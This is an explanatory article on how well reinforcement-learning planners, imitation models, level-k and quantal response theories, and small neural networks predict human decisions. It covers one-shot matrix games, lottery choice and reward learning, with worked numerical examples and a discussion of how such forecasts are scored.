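# How well reinforcement-learning planners and other learned models predict human decisions in games, negotiation and politics

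## What is a reinforcement-learning planner, and what counts as predicting a human decision?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward, a number its designers assign to outcomes. A reinforcement-learning planner combines what it has learned with a search through possible futures. Before it acts, it simulates what would follow from each available choice and compares the results. Programs of this kind play chess and Go better than any person. Psychologists, economists and computer scientists also use the same methods, along with other models learned from data, to forecast what people will choose in experiments, games, negotiations and elections. Any model that produces such a forecast is a human model, however it works. Choosing well is a different task from forecasting what people will choose, and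 success at one is weak evidence of success at the other.

### Learning from reward and searching ahead

Take a game with two rooms. In the first room a player can take 4 points and stop, or walk on for nothing into a second room, where one door pays 10 points and the other pays 2. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each possible choice in each situation. "Walk on, then open the 10-point door" is a policy, and so is "toss a coin in both rooms". The return is the sum of all rewards from now until the end, with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

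G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

*Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, defines the value function as the return a player can expect from each situation under a given policy. With γ = 0.9, walking on and opening the better door returns 0.9 × 10 = 9, compared with 4 for stopping. If the player opens doors at random, the second room is worth only 6, so walking on returns 0.9 × 6 = 5.4.

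A program that starts without this knowledge has to estimate the values. If its first estimate for the second room is 0, taking the 4 points looks best, and it would never discover otherwise unless it sometimes chose at random. Reinforcement-learning programs make exploratory choices for this reason. When one of these choices leads to the 10-point door, the program updates its estimate. A common rule moves the old estimate a fixed fraction of the way towards the new result. If the fraction is a half, the first visit raises the estimate from 0 to 5. Walking on then looks better than taking the 4 points, since 0.9 × 5 is 4.5. Later visits raise the estimate to 7.5 and then 8.75.

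A program can list every path through two rooms, but chess has too many, so the program has to search selectively. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how the program AlphaZero does this. A neural network takes in a board position and outputs a probability for each move and a single number, the value, that estimates how the game will end. The search then simulates games from the current position, favouring moves that it has rarely tried, that the network rates as probable, and that have led to positions of high estimated value. The program chooses its move based on how often the search visited each one. AlphaZero learned from games against itself (self-play), starting with random moves and using no human games. Training pushes the value estimate towards the actual result of each game and the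 move probabilities towards those that the search produced.

Nothing in that procedure refers to what a person would do. If 100 people played the two-room game and 70 of them took the 4 points, perhaps because they distrusted the second room or wanted to be finished, the planner would be wrong about those 70, even though walking on does pay more. Modellers often add noise by letting the probability of a choice rise smoothly with its value, but under any such rule walking on remains the more likely choice. To predict the majority correctly, they have to change what the planner maximises or expects. A discount factor below 0.4 would work, because 10 points later would then be worth less than 4 points now. Researchers can fit a number like that to data on people, and the result is a human model with a planner inside it. Without such fitting, a planner predicts people well only where they pursue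 the same reward and also find the best way to get it.

### Copying people instead

Behavioural cloning, also called imitation learning, trains a model on records of human choices, each of which pairs a situation with what a person did in it. The model assigns a probability to every option, and training raises the probability of the option the person took. The network can have the same design as AlphaZero's, and the move-probability part of the training formula can be the same too, except that the target is the human's move instead of the outcome of the program's own search. In the two-room game, a cloned model would learn to predict stopping with a probability of about 70%, whether or not its input included the points behind the doors.

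An imitation model has little to learn from when records of human decisions are scarce, while a planner can compute a move in a position that nobody has ever reached. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) reports that in board games, imitation predicts people well but can play worse than the experts it copies, whereas self-play and search produce strong play that often looks unlike the experts' play.

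### When the outcome depends on someone else

When there is a second decision-maker, the best choice depends on what the other one does. In the game of Chicken, a standard example, two drivers head towards each other, and each can stay on course or swerve. The payoffs below are from *Reinforcement Learning*, with driver 1's first in each cell.

| | Driver 2 stays | Driver 2 swerves |
|---|---|---|
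| Driver 1 stays | 0, 0 | 7, 2 |
| Driver 1 swerves | 2, 7 | 6, 6 |

A best response is the choice that gives a player the highest average payoff, given what they expect the others to do. If driver 1 expects driver 2 to stay with probability p, staying gives an average payoff of 7(1 − p) and swerving gives 2p + 6(1 − p). Staying is the best response when p is below one third, and swerving is the best response when p is above it. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which each is a best response to the others. Chicken has three Nash equilibria. In two of them, one driver stays and the other swerves. In the third, both drivers randomise, staying with probability one third, and each gets 4.67 on average. Both would get 6 if they both swerved, but that is not an equilibrium because either driver could gain by staying instead.

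The definition of equilibrium does not single out one of the three, so it does not give a unique forecast here. It also rests on two strong assumptions about the players, which Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2025) identify in *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning*. Mutual consistency means that the players' beliefs about each other's strategies fit together, and mutual rationality means that each player responds to those beliefs in the best way. People often violate both assumptions.

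A planner that has to act among people therefore needs to forecast what they will do to work out its own best choice. If real drivers stay half the time, swerving scores 4 on average and staying scores 3.5. If they stay one time in five, staying scores 5.6 and swerving 5.2. Self-play uses a copy of the program in place of the other people. The copy is a sound substitute in two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss and nothing is hidden, because self-play can converge to an equilibrium in these games, and an equilibrium strategy then protects against any opponent, including a human. In games with hidden information or partly shared interests, self-play may cycle without settling, and the copy may be a poor stand-in for a person. The alternative is to learn an opponent model from what the others have done, which amounts to behavioural cloning inside a planner. A program can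 also use such a forecast to steer people, which raises the question of manipulation.

### Whose choice, and in which situation

"Predicting human decisions" covers tasks that vary widely in difficulty. The easiest is often to forecast the share of a group that will choose each option. Zhu and colleagues, for example, compare models that predict the fraction of participants who pick a given row of a payoff table. A model can get that fraction exactly right without predicting which participants will pick that row.

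Groups can also show patterns that none of their members show. Suppose a group splits into three equal camps. One ranks snack x above y above z, another ranks y above z above x, and the last ranks z above x above y. Every person is consistent, yet two thirds prefer x to y, two thirds y to z, and two thirds z to x. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) points to snack choices where a mixture like this could explain the group rates. So a theory of individual choice may fail on group data even if it is true of every individual.

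To forecast one person, a model needs information about that person, such as earlier choices. *Cross-Centaur* (2026) sets a demanding version of this task, giving the model a participant's trial-by-trial choices in one psychological task and asking it to predict the same participant's choices in a different one. Average accuracy doesn't show how errors are distributed across people. If each person makes five choices, an accuracy of 80% may mean that the model gets four out of five right for everybody, or that it gets all five right for 80% of people and none right for the rest. *Understanding Human Perception of Representation in Citizens' Assemblies* (2026) avoids this problem by counting correct predictions for each person.

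A flexible model can memorise its data, so researchers routinely fit it on one part and score it on another part that they held back. In *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models*, Liang (2025) distinguishes this check from a harder one, where the test data come from a different setting. For example, a development economist may have to forecast the take-up of small loans in one village from records of other villages. The difference between the situations a model was trained on and those in which people use it is called distribution shift. No two treaty talks or elections are quite alike, so a good score on held-back data from a single experiment is weak evidence of how well the model will predict either.

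### Scoring a forecast

Accuracy is the share of cases in which the person made the choice that the model rated most probable. For board games, this is usually called move-matching accuracy. In the example of the 100 players, 70 took the 4 points (A) and 30 walked on (B). A model without information on individuals has to make the same prediction for all 100, so its best guess is always A and its accuracy cannot exceed 70%.

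Accuracy ignores how confident the forecast was. Log-likelihood takes that into account: it is the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to the choice the person made, and it is higher when that probability was higher. Researchers often reverse the sign and average over cases, which turns it into a cost, in units called nats when the logarithm is the natural one. A model that gives A the probability q pays on average

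−(0.7 ln q + 0.3 ln(1 − q)).

| Forecast | Accuracy | Average cost in nats |
|---|---|---|
| A at 50% (coin flip) | 50% | 0.693 |
| A at 60% | 70% | 0.632 |
| A at 70% | 70% | 0.611 |
| A at 90% | 70% | 0.765 |
| B for certain (the planner) | 30% | infinite |

The 70% and 90% forecasts have the same accuracy, but the 90% forecast is overconfident and has a higher loss than a coin flip, as does any forecast that gives A more than roughly 86%. The planner's loss is infinite because it assigned zero probability to something that 70 people did. Someone preparing for a negotiation needs to know whether the chance of a refusal is 10% or 30%, and accuracy cannot distinguish the two.

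Neither score means much without a baseline. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, note that 55% accuracy would be a striking success in predicting whether a stock will rise or fall from its past returns, but a dismal result in predicting the Earth's movement. The most common baseline is uniform guessing, which scores 50% with two options and about 3% with thirty legal chess moves. Always predicting the most frequent choice is a harder baseline to beat. It scores 70% on the 100 players, so an elaborate model with 70% accuracy would be no improvement.

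The noise ceiling is the best score any model could reach, given how much people differ from one another and how much each person's own choices vary. For the 100 players it is 70% accuracy, or a log loss of 0.611 nats, as long as the model has no information on individuals. How much such information could help depends on what produces the 70–30 split. If 70 people would always choose A and 30 always B, a model that knew enough about each person could approach 100%. If all 100 are alike and each chooses A seven times in ten, the ceiling stays at 70% however much the model knows about them. To tell the two cases apart, the experimenter has to put the same question to the same people again. Snoek, Jack and colleagues (2023) similarly point out in *Testing, explaining, and exploring models of facial expressions of emotions* that a single model for everybody cannot, by definition, explain why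 different people label the same face differently.

Researchers have to estimate the ceiling, and with few people the estimate is rough. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* gives an upper and a lower bound. The upper bound is the accuracy of the prediction that best fits all participants, with each person's own data included. The lower bound is the accuracy of predicting each person from the others alone. If 70 of 100 players choose A, both bounds are 70%. If two of three players choose A, the upper bound is 67% but the lower bound is only 33%, because leaving out an A-chooser leaves a tie, where a guess is right half the time, and leaving out the B-chooser leads to a wrong prediction. The usual estimators can also be biased. Maier, Gruaz and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores*, found that existing methods for brain recordings underestimate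 the ceiling in various settings, which would make a model look closer to perfect than it is.

Completeness puts the baseline and the ceiling into a single number. Fudenberg and colleagues define it as the share of the achievable improvement that a model achieves:

completeness = (error of naive rule − error of model) / (error of naive rule − lowest achievable error)

If error is measured in nats and the naive rule is a coin flip, the 60% forecast has a completeness of (0.693 − 0.632) / (0.693 − 0.611), or about 74%. The 70% forecast has a completeness of 100%, and the 90% forecast about −87%. If error is measured by accuracy, all three are 100% complete. A completeness figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which error measure was used.

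Liang explains that low completeness means a better model could extract more from the same information, while a model that is nearly complete but still often wrong needs new information. The 70% forecast is complete but wrong about 30 people in 100, so only facts about the players could improve it. Completeness can also be high just because a model is flexible enough to fit almost any pattern, including the real one. *Theory as data compression* (2026) therefore considers completeness alongside restrictiveness, a measure of how badly a model fits made-up data.

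The lowest achievable error is the hardest term in the formula to estimate. Fudenberg and colleagues estimate it with a lookup table, which records what people did in each situation and predicts that they will do the same again. This requires many observations of every situation, which researchers can collect in laboratories but rarely in negotiations or polling. Without enough observations, researchers use the error of a flexible machine-learning model instead. Zhu and colleagues use a neural network, so a model with 100% completeness in their work predicts as well as that network. A better network would lower every other model's completeness score.

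## How well can a person's first choice in an unfamiliar game of strategy be predicted?

The best models predict how a group will split between two options in a new game to within about 10 percentage points. They are much less accurate at predicting what any one player will choose. Even a forecaster who knew the exact split in every game could correctly predict at most about 80% of individual choices.

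Both figures come from one-shot matrix games. Two people see a table of payoffs, each chooses once without knowing what the other will do, and neither sees a result until the experiment ends. Economists call these choices initial play because the players can't learn from experience as they could in repeated play. The games leave out most of what makes negotiation hard, but researchers can use them to collect thousands of choices in thousands of different situations.

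### Level-k reasoning, noise and risk aversion

In the following example from Zhu and colleagues, the participant picks a row and a stranger picks a column. Each cell lists the participant's points first.

| | Other chooses C | Other chooses D |
|---|---|---|
| You choose A | 17, 20 | 30, 7 |
| You choose B | 34, 2 | 15, 2 |

In every Nash equilibrium of this game, the row player picks B, so equilibrium theory predicts that everyone in that role will. If there were any chance of the row player picking A, the column player would do better with C, and against C the row player gets 34 from B and only 17 from A.

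Level-k models assume that people take only a few steps of reasoning about each other. A level-0 player picks at random. A level-1 player assumes that the opponent is level-0 and chooses the best response, a level-2 player does the same against a level-1 opponent, and so on. A level-1 row player expects C and D with equal probability, so A is worth an average of (17 + 30)/2 = 23.5 points and B is worth (34 + 15)/2 = 24.5. The player therefore chooses B. A level-2 row player expects the column player to choose C, because a level-1 column player would average (20 + 2)/2 = 11 points from C and (7 + 2)/2 = 4.5 from D. The level-2 row player also chooses B, which gives 34 points against C, while A gives 17.

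Both of them should pick B, but a gap of 1 point is much easier to overlook than a gap of 17. Quantal response models take account of this by making mistakes rarer the more they cost. With two options, the probability of choosing A is

p(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−η[EU(A) − EU(B)]))

EU(A) is the expected utility of A, meaning its average value given what the player believes about the opponent. The parameter η sets how sharply the player responds to differences in value. At η = 0 the player tosses a coin, and as η grows the choice approaches a best response. If utility is simply points, the formula gives these probabilities of choosing B:

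| η | Level-1 | Level-2, certain of C | Level-2, expecting a noisy opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 52% | 85% | 65% |
| 0.5 | 62% | over 99% | over 99% |

In the last column, the row player allows for the column player's mistakes. With η = 0.1, a level-1 column player picks C only 66% of the time, which cuts B's advantage from 17 points to 6.

Risk aversion can change which option a player prefers. Zhu and colleagues replace x points with a utility of (1 − e^(−αx))/α, which rises more slowly as x grows. B's payoffs (34 or 15) are more spread out than A's (30 or 17), so risk aversion lowers B's value more. With α = 0.05, a level-1 player values A the same as a certain 22.5 points and B the same as a certain 22.3, and so slightly prefers A. Depending on the parameters, the predicted probability of choosing B can range from just under one half to nearly 1. Researchers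 have to estimate the parameters from choices in other games.

### What 93,460 choices show

Zhu and colleagues recruited 4,900 people in the United States through the online platform Prolific, and 4,673 of them finished. Each played 20 games, with a new opponent every time, for a total of 93,460 decisions. The games came from 1,208 computer-generated payoff tables, with payoffs from 1 to 50. Each table counts as two games, one from each player's position, which gives 2,416 games. The researchers kept only tables with at least one equilibrium in which neither player randomises. Each point was worth one cent and only one of the 20 games counted for the bonus, so the most anyone could earn as a bonus was 50 cents.

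The models predicted the share of participants who chose A in games that were not used to fit the models. In the table below, the typical miss is the root-mean-square difference between the predicted and observed shares, calculated from the errors listed in Zhu and colleagues' 2024 preprint.

| Model | Typical miss, in percentage points | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| Coin flip | 30 | 0% |
| Nash equilibrium | 40 | 22% |
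| Level-1, with fixed noise and risk aversion | 15 | 82% |
| Level-2, with separate fixed noise for self and opponent, and risk aversion | 13 | 86% |
| Level-2, with a neural network setting both noise levels | 10 | 96% |
| Mixture of levels, with neural networks setting the mixture and both noise levels | 10 | 97% |
| Neural network alone | 9 | 100% |

Nash equilibrium has larger prediction errors than a coin flip because it often predicts that everybody will make the same choice. Its completeness, 24% in the preprint, is positive only because the researchers based that figure solely on R², which measures how well forecasts track differences between games. Equilibrium predictions tend to be in the right direction but are far too extreme.

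A level-1 model with one noise parameter and one risk parameter for all 2,416 games already does most of the work. To improve on it, Zhu and colleagues let a neural network read the eight payoffs of a game and output a value of η for that game, which then goes into the same formula as before. This raised the completeness of the level-1 model from 82% to 91%. In the level-2 version with 96%, networks also set how noisy the player expects the opponent to be. So the older theories had the form of the reasoning roughly right, and their main mistake was to assume that people are equally precise in every game. The fitted players also responded to payoffs much more sharply than they expected their opponents to, with average values of η of 9.28 for themselves and 1.09 for the other side. (These are on the model's own utility scale, so they are not comparable with the values in the worked example.)

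The network that sets the 100% mark predicts choices directly from payoffs, with no built-in theory of reasoning. Some of its 9-point error is unavoidable because only about 39 people, on average, chose in each game. A share based on 39 people typically differs by six or seven points from the share in a very large group. Without this sampling error, the network would miss by five or six points, so a better network could not improve much on these forecasts.

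Zhu and colleagues also tested the models on 500 new games with 1,008 new participants, and the ranking of the models and the size of their errors were much the same. But the same program had generated the new games and the participants came from the same platform, so this did not test the models under distribution shift. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026) later used the original games to test language models, not new people. Zhu and colleagues caution that in real life the outcomes, the opponent's intentions and even the available strategies can be ambiguous, whereas a payoff table lists the options and outcomes explicitly.

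### What makes a game hard to play

To explain the network's noise estimates, Zhu and colleagues looked for features of the payoff table that predict them. They used LASSO regression, which drops features that add little to the prediction. Their complexity index is the weighted sum of the remaining features.

Two features matter most. Play is noisier the more the player's highest possible payoff exceeds the opponent's, and less noisy when some equilibrium gives both players their highest possible payoffs. The spread and size of the player's own payoffs, the number of reasoning steps needed to settle on a choice, and a measure called excess dissimilarity matter less. In the example game, B beats A by 17 points in one column and loses by 15 in the other. The average size of these differences is 16, but the rows' average payoffs differ by only 1 point, so the excess dissimilarity is 15. It would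 be zero if one row were better in both columns, and the player would face no trade-off.

In games with a high index, the share of people choosing an option depends less on how much better that option is. People also take longer over these games, but the correlation between the index and response time is only 0.21 (0.23 in the follow-up). Participants in the follow-up also rated how sure they were of having made their best choice, and their uncertainty had a correlation of 0.24 with the index. The index therefore accounts for about 4% to 6% of the variation between games in response time or uncertainty, compared with a third of the variation in the network's noise estimates. It is related to difficulty but is a weak guide to how hard people will find a particular game.

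### Does a good forecast need a theory of how people reason?

Behavioural theories had already predicted choices better than equilibrium on smaller datasets. In *Predicting Human Behavior in Unrepeated, Simultaneous-Move Games*, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2013) pooled ten earlier studies with 142 games and 13,863 choices. In 82% of the games, every Nash equilibrium gave zero probability to at least one action that a participant chose. They therefore had to add a chance of random choice to the equilibrium forecast before they could score it. The best of the five established behavioural models was quantal level-k, which assumes that people reason only a limited number of steps ahead and are less likely to make a mistake the more it would reduce their payoff. Models with only one of these assumptions generally did worse.

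Treating fitted parameters as facts about the mind is risky. For example, an influential recommendation for a related model, Poisson cognitive hierarchy, was to assume that people take 1.5 steps of reasoning on average. Wright and Leyton-Brown estimated an average between 0.51 and 0.59, which would put more than half of all players at level 0, choosing at random. But only level-0 players make mistakes in this model, so the low estimate may only reflect errors made by people who do reason.

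*Deep Learning for Predicting Human Strategic Behavior* (Hartford, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) replaced the hand-built components of earlier models with a neural network, later called GameNet. The network treats all rows alike and all columns alike, so it can handle payoff tables of any size and its forecasts do not depend on the order of the options. It beat the best earlier model on data from nine studies. The version that predicted best did not use the optional layers for reasoning about the opponent's reasoning, which seemed to suggest that a forecaster could do without modeling how players think about each other.

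D'Eon, Murad and colleagues (2025) overturned that conclusion in *ElementaryNet*. They proved that the part of GameNet meant to describe unstrategic players can itself compute a response to the opponent's likely move. They then built a network that cannot do this, because it first reduces the two payoffs in each cell to a single number, such as their sum or difference. A model needs the opponent's payoffs to anticipate the opponent's move and the player's own payoffs to respond well, and after this reduction it can no longer do both. On 26,553 choices in 366 games, the restricted network alone predicted worse than a behavioural model with two parameters. When D'Eon and colleagues added a single round of strategic response, it matched GameNet. Good forecasts in these games therefore seem to require some representation of strategic reasoning, whether built in or learned.

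Choices between lotteries, such as a sure $3 against an 80% chance of $4, involve no opponent and show more clearly what theory adds to machine learning. *Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning* (Plonsky, Apel and colleagues, 2019) reports a tournament in which teams received data on 210 lottery problems and predicted how often people would choose each option in 60 new ones. The organisers expressed accuracy as an equivalent number of observations. A score of 20 means that the model predicts the next person's choice about as well as the average of 20 other people's choices does.

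| Submission | Equivalent number of observations | Rank out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Machine learning with behavioural theory (winner) | 23.7 | 1 |
| Best behavioural theory without machine learning | 22.7 | 2 |
| Machine learning without behavioural theory | 15.2 | 16 |

The winner's inputs included the forecasts of a psychological model called BEAST and features derived from its assumptions. *Predicting Human Choice Between Textually Described Lotteries* (2025) describes BEAST as a model in which people mentally sample possible outcomes, with some bias, and are also sensitive to expected values. Adding theory to machine learning improved predictions here by the equivalent of about eight observations, while adding machine learning to theory improved them by the equivalent of one, which could be due to chance. Different teams built these models, so the comparison is loose. But when Plonsky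 and colleagues retrained the winning algorithm without BEAST's forecasts, or without the features derived from its assumptions, its predictions got worse.

The quality of the theory also mattered. On lotteries with known probabilities and no feedback, a standard learning algorithm scored 16.75 with BEAST's forecasts as an input, but at most 7.57 with forecasts from cumulative prospect theory, a leading theory of risky choice.

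The network that Zhu and colleagues trained without theory beat every behavioural model, which seems to contradict the tournament's result. The amount of data probably explains much of the difference, since they had more than ten times as many games as the tournament had training problems. They also found that the parameters of behavioural models shift from one game to the next. They cite a large study of lotteries by Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021), *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, as earlier evidence of such shifts between problems.

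### The choice of games matters

How predictable people look depends heavily on which games they play. In *Predicting and Understanding Initial Play*, Fudenberg and Liang (2019) predicted the most common choice in games with three options per player, so random guessing scores 33%. They used three sets of games. The first had 86 games from earlier laboratory studies, and the second had 200 games with random payoffs. For the third, they trained an algorithm to estimate how often people would make the risk-averse level-1 choice, and kept 200 random games where the estimate was below half.

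| Games | Level-1 | Level-1 with risk aversion | Equilibrium that is best for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 86 laboratory games | 72% | 79% | 38% |
| 200 random games | 87% | 92% | 55% |
| 200 games designed to defeat level-1 | 36% | 38% | 65% |

The last column is for a rule that predicts the equilibrium both players prefer to every other equilibrium, and guesses if there is none. In one of the designed games, 72% of participants chose a row that could give both players 90 points, although another row paid slightly more on average (57.3 points against 55). Level-1 ignores the opponent's payoffs and would have predicted a different row. Fudenberg and Liang then trained a decision tree to choose between this rule and risk-averse level-1 for each game. The combination got 79% of all 486 games right, compared with 68% for risk-averse level-1 alone.

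A model with 92% accuracy on one set of games can therefore be barely better than guessing on another set with the same format and similar participants. The figures from Zhu and colleagues also depend on their mix of games. In 87.5% of the game types they generated, at least one player had an option that was better whatever the other player did, and they deliberately included fewer games of these types.

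### From groups to individuals

Almost all of these results concern groups. In the data of Zhu and colleagues, a forecast of 50% for every game has a root-mean-square error of 30 percentage points against the observed shares. On average, then, at most about 80% of players choose the majority option, which limits accuracy in predicting a single player's choice to about 80%.

In Fudenberg and Liang's three-option games, the level-1 model predicted 43% of individual choices correctly, and their best decision tree predicted 56%. Always predicting the option that turned out to be most popular in each game would have scored 64.5%. To do better, a model has to distinguish between players, which neither research team tried to do. Zhu and colleagues had 20 choices from each participant but focused on differences between games.

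*Modeling Human Behavior with Type Vectors Using AI* (2026) uses a newer, larger dataset of 119,147 choices by 78,657 people, mostly university students who played economic games in class. None of the games are matrix games, and in many of them players choose an amount instead of picking from two or three options. In the dictator game, for example, one player decides how much of 100 to give to a passive partner. The average was 25.7 with a standard deviation of 21.7, so even a perfect forecast of the average would typically be wrong by about 20 for an individual. Most participants played only a few of the ten roles. Only 1,734 played at least five, leaving 9,269 choices for studying whether a person's behavior in one game helps predict their behavior in another.

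## Do people learn and plan as reinforcement-learning algorithms do?

People tend to repeat choices that paid off, and they think ahead before they move, much as reinforcement-learning programs do. But the standard algorithms don't match the details of how people learn or plan. Small neural networks trained on people's choices predict those choices better than the usual learning rules do. In unfamiliar board games, a model that looks one move ahead predicts people's moves much better than one that searches deeply.

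### Learning from one reward at a time

When people choose repeatedly and see what they earn, unlike in the one-shot matrix games, modellers usually assume that they keep an estimate, Q, of what each option is worth. After every result they move it part of the way towards the reward, as the learning program in the two-room game did:

Q ← Q + α(r − Q)

Here r is the reward, r − Q is the prediction error, and α is a learning rate between 0 and 1. Suppose a player values an option at 0.5 and α is 0.2. A reward of 1 raises the value to 0.6, while a reward of 0 lowers it to 0.4. The latest reward always makes up 20% of the new estimate, the one before it 16%, and the one before that 12.8%. If people learn by this rule, they average their past rewards and give less weight to older ones.

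The values then go into the same noisy choice formula as in the matrix games. With η = 5, a player who values one option at 0.6 and the other at 0.4 picks the better one 73% of the time. Researchers look for the α and η that make a person's recorded choices most likely.

In *Predicting How People Play Games*, Erev and Roth (1998) tested rules of this type on experiments in which people played the same game at least 100 times and the only equilibrium required randomising. Their simplest model adds each payoff to a running total for the option that earned it, and chooses each option with a probability proportional to its total. To predict each experiment, they used parameters fitted to the other experiments. Even with a single parameter, the model predicted play better than equilibrium did, and it improved when they gave older payoffs less weight and added some experimentation.

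This model ignores what the other options would have earned. In a game of rock-paper-scissors that gives 3 points for a win, 0 for a tie and −1 for a loss, a player who chooses rock against paper loses a point but can see that scissors would have earned 3. *Experience-weighted Attraction Learning in Normal Form Games* (Camerer and Ho, 1999) added a parameter δ for the weight of such forgone payoffs. Scissors gets no credit at δ = 0, credit for 1.5 points at δ = 0.5, and credit for all 3 at δ = 1. With δ = 1 and suitable settings for how fast experience fades, the model behaves like a player who forecasts the opponent's move from past moves and responds to the forecast. Camerer and Ho fitted the model to part of each of three datasets and predicted the rest. Their estimates of δ were mostly around 0.5, and the combined model generally predicted better than either reinforcement or forecasting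 alone.

An algorithm that fits past games well may still react to a new opponent differently from a person. Shachat and Swarthout (2012), in *Learning about learning in games through experimental control of strategic interdependence*, had people play repeatedly against programs that ran either reinforcement learning or experience-weighted attraction. When the programs faced opponents they could exploit, they shifted systematically towards the better reply, although too weakly to earn more. The people played in much the same way whichever kind of opponent they faced. Someone who used these algorithms to model people would therefore overestimate how much people respond to an opponent's predictable habits.

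### The two-step task

Psychologists call the update rule model-free because it uses no knowledge of how actions lead to outcomes. A model-based learner uses such knowledge to calculate what an action is worth, as the planner in the two-room game did. In *Model-based influences on humans’ choices and striatal prediction errors* (2011), Daw, Gershman and colleagues devised a task in which the two kinds of learner make different choices.

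On each trial, the participant picks one of two symbols, A or B. A leads to a pink screen 70% of the time and to a blue screen 30% of the time, and B does the reverse. On either screen, the participant picks one of two further symbols, which may pay money. The chances of payment drift slowly, so the participant has reason to keep learning.

The most informative trials are those in which A leads to the blue screen, against the odds, and the participant then wins. Suppose that both screens were worth 0.5 before the trial and that the win raises the blue one to 0.6. A model-free learner credits A, which came before the win, and picks it again. A model-based learner takes into account that B is the more reliable route to the blue screen:

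value of A = 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.53

value of B = 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.57

This learner switches to B.

The 17 participants used both model-free and model-based learning. A win made them more likely to repeat their first choice, but less so when the win followed an unusual transition. Daw and colleagues then fitted a model that takes a weighted average of the two kinds of value. For the median participant, the weights were 61% model-free and 39% model-based. The model's forecasts were still far from certain, even on the choices used to fit it. Over roughly 400 choices per person, its median log loss was about 0.50 nats per choice, compared with 0.69 for a coin flip.

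Researchers dispute how to interpret the 61–39 split. In *Humans primarily use model-based inference in the two-stage task*, Hare and Feher da Silva (2020) gave people more detailed instructions and found that their choices became mainly model-based, with little or no simple model-free influence. In *Model-free or muddled models in the two stage task?*, they argue that a person who plans with a mistaken picture of the task can look like a mixture of both learners. For example, someone might wrongly infer from a win on the blue screen that A now leads there more often. That person would pick A again, as a model-free learner would, but would be using a model to choose.

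The test can also wrongly indicate planning. In an earlier paper, *A note on the analysis of two-stage task results* (2018), the same two researchers showed that under certain changes to the design, purely model-free agents produce the pattern that researchers usually take as a sign of planning. The original task may also have discouraged planning, since *Conflict and competition between model-based and model-free control* (2022) notes that planning barely increased the reward.

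Other researchers still find model-free learning. *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?* (2019) reports evidence for both model-free learning and planning over whole sequences of actions in a variant of the task. In a doctoral thesis at the California Institute of Technology, Weilun Ding studied a large group of participants and found signals of both kinds of learning in the striatum, a brain area involved in learning from reward.

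Everyone in this dispute accepts that people use what they know about the structure of a task. For forecasting, the effect of the instructions may matter more than the exact split. Two people with the same history of rewards can choose differently if they understand the rules differently, and a weight estimated under one set of instructions may be wrong under another.

### What the standard rules leave out

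A recurrent neural network carries a few numbers forward from one trial to the next and updates them after each result. In that respect it resembles a learner who updates Q, but the researcher does not specify the update rule, and training finds one that fits the data. Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025), in *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, compared such networks with more than ten established models on three human tasks:

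- choosing among three options whose chances of reward sometimes change (1,010 people)
- choosing among four options whose payoffs drift (918 people)
- the two-step task (1,961 people)

Each person completed 150 to 200 trials. Networks with 2 to 4 units predicted choices better than every established model that tracked the same number of quantities, and networks with 5 to 20 units predicted best.

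A more flexible model could predict choices better just because it is flexible, so Ji-An and colleagues also trained networks on choices by simulated reinforcement-learning agents. On those choices, the networks predicted only as well as the model that had produced them. Their advantage on real choices is therefore good evidence that living learners do something that the standard rules leave out. The researchers examined the trained networks and found, among other things, that learning rates varied and that the tendency to repeat choices depended on the learner's current state.

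The networks need a lot of data. A network with one or two units has 40 to 80 parameters, whereas the established models have 2 to 10. In the animal experiments, a network needed 500 to 3,000 trials from one animal before it predicted better than the simpler models. Ji-An and colleagues reduced this by training a large network on all individuals, then training a small network for each one to imitate the large network's forecasts. This cut the number of trials needed for one mouse from 3,000 to 350. The method works only if many other individuals have done the same task. Besides forecasting, a recurrent model of people can be used to train a program to steer them.

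### Memory and habit

Accurate predictions from a network do not show which psychological process it has captured. Anne Collins (2025), in *A habit and working memory model as an alternative account of human reward-based learning*, proposes that much of what looks like reinforcement learning is a combination of two simpler processes, habit and working memory. Her evidence comes from seven datasets with 594 participants, who saw pictures one at a time and learned by trial and error which of three keys went with each. Each block had two to six pictures. People can remember the right keys for two pictures, but six overload their memory, so any slower kind of learning has more influence on what they do.

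Each picture has two wrong keys. Under the prediction-error rule, every failure lowers the value of the key pressed, so when people make a mistake, they should tend to press the wrong key they have tried less often. They did so when a block had few pictures. With six pictures, this tendency disappeared in four of the five datasets with blocks of that size. In two datasets, most of people's late mistakes in large blocks repeated their earlier ones.

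Collins explains this with a fast working memory that soon forgets and a slow habit that strengthens whichever key the person pressed for a picture, right or wrong. The habit follows the update rule with r = 1 after every response. A mistake therefore raises the value of the wrong key from 0.5 to 0.6, whereas the standard rule would lower it to 0.4.

On its own, such a habit would never do better than chance. But when memory guides people towards the right keys, the habit makes them more likely to press those keys again. In Collins's simulations of a task with two options, the habit came to favour the better option much as a reinforcement learner would. Researchers who used only two-option tasks could easily have mistaken the habit for reinforcement learning.

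A model of this type fitted best in all seven datasets, including one in which the feedback was sometimes false, but all seven came from versions of one task. Collins also found that a model with reinforcement learning as a third process fits less well but can still reproduce the pattern of errors, so the data do not rule out some reinforcement learning.

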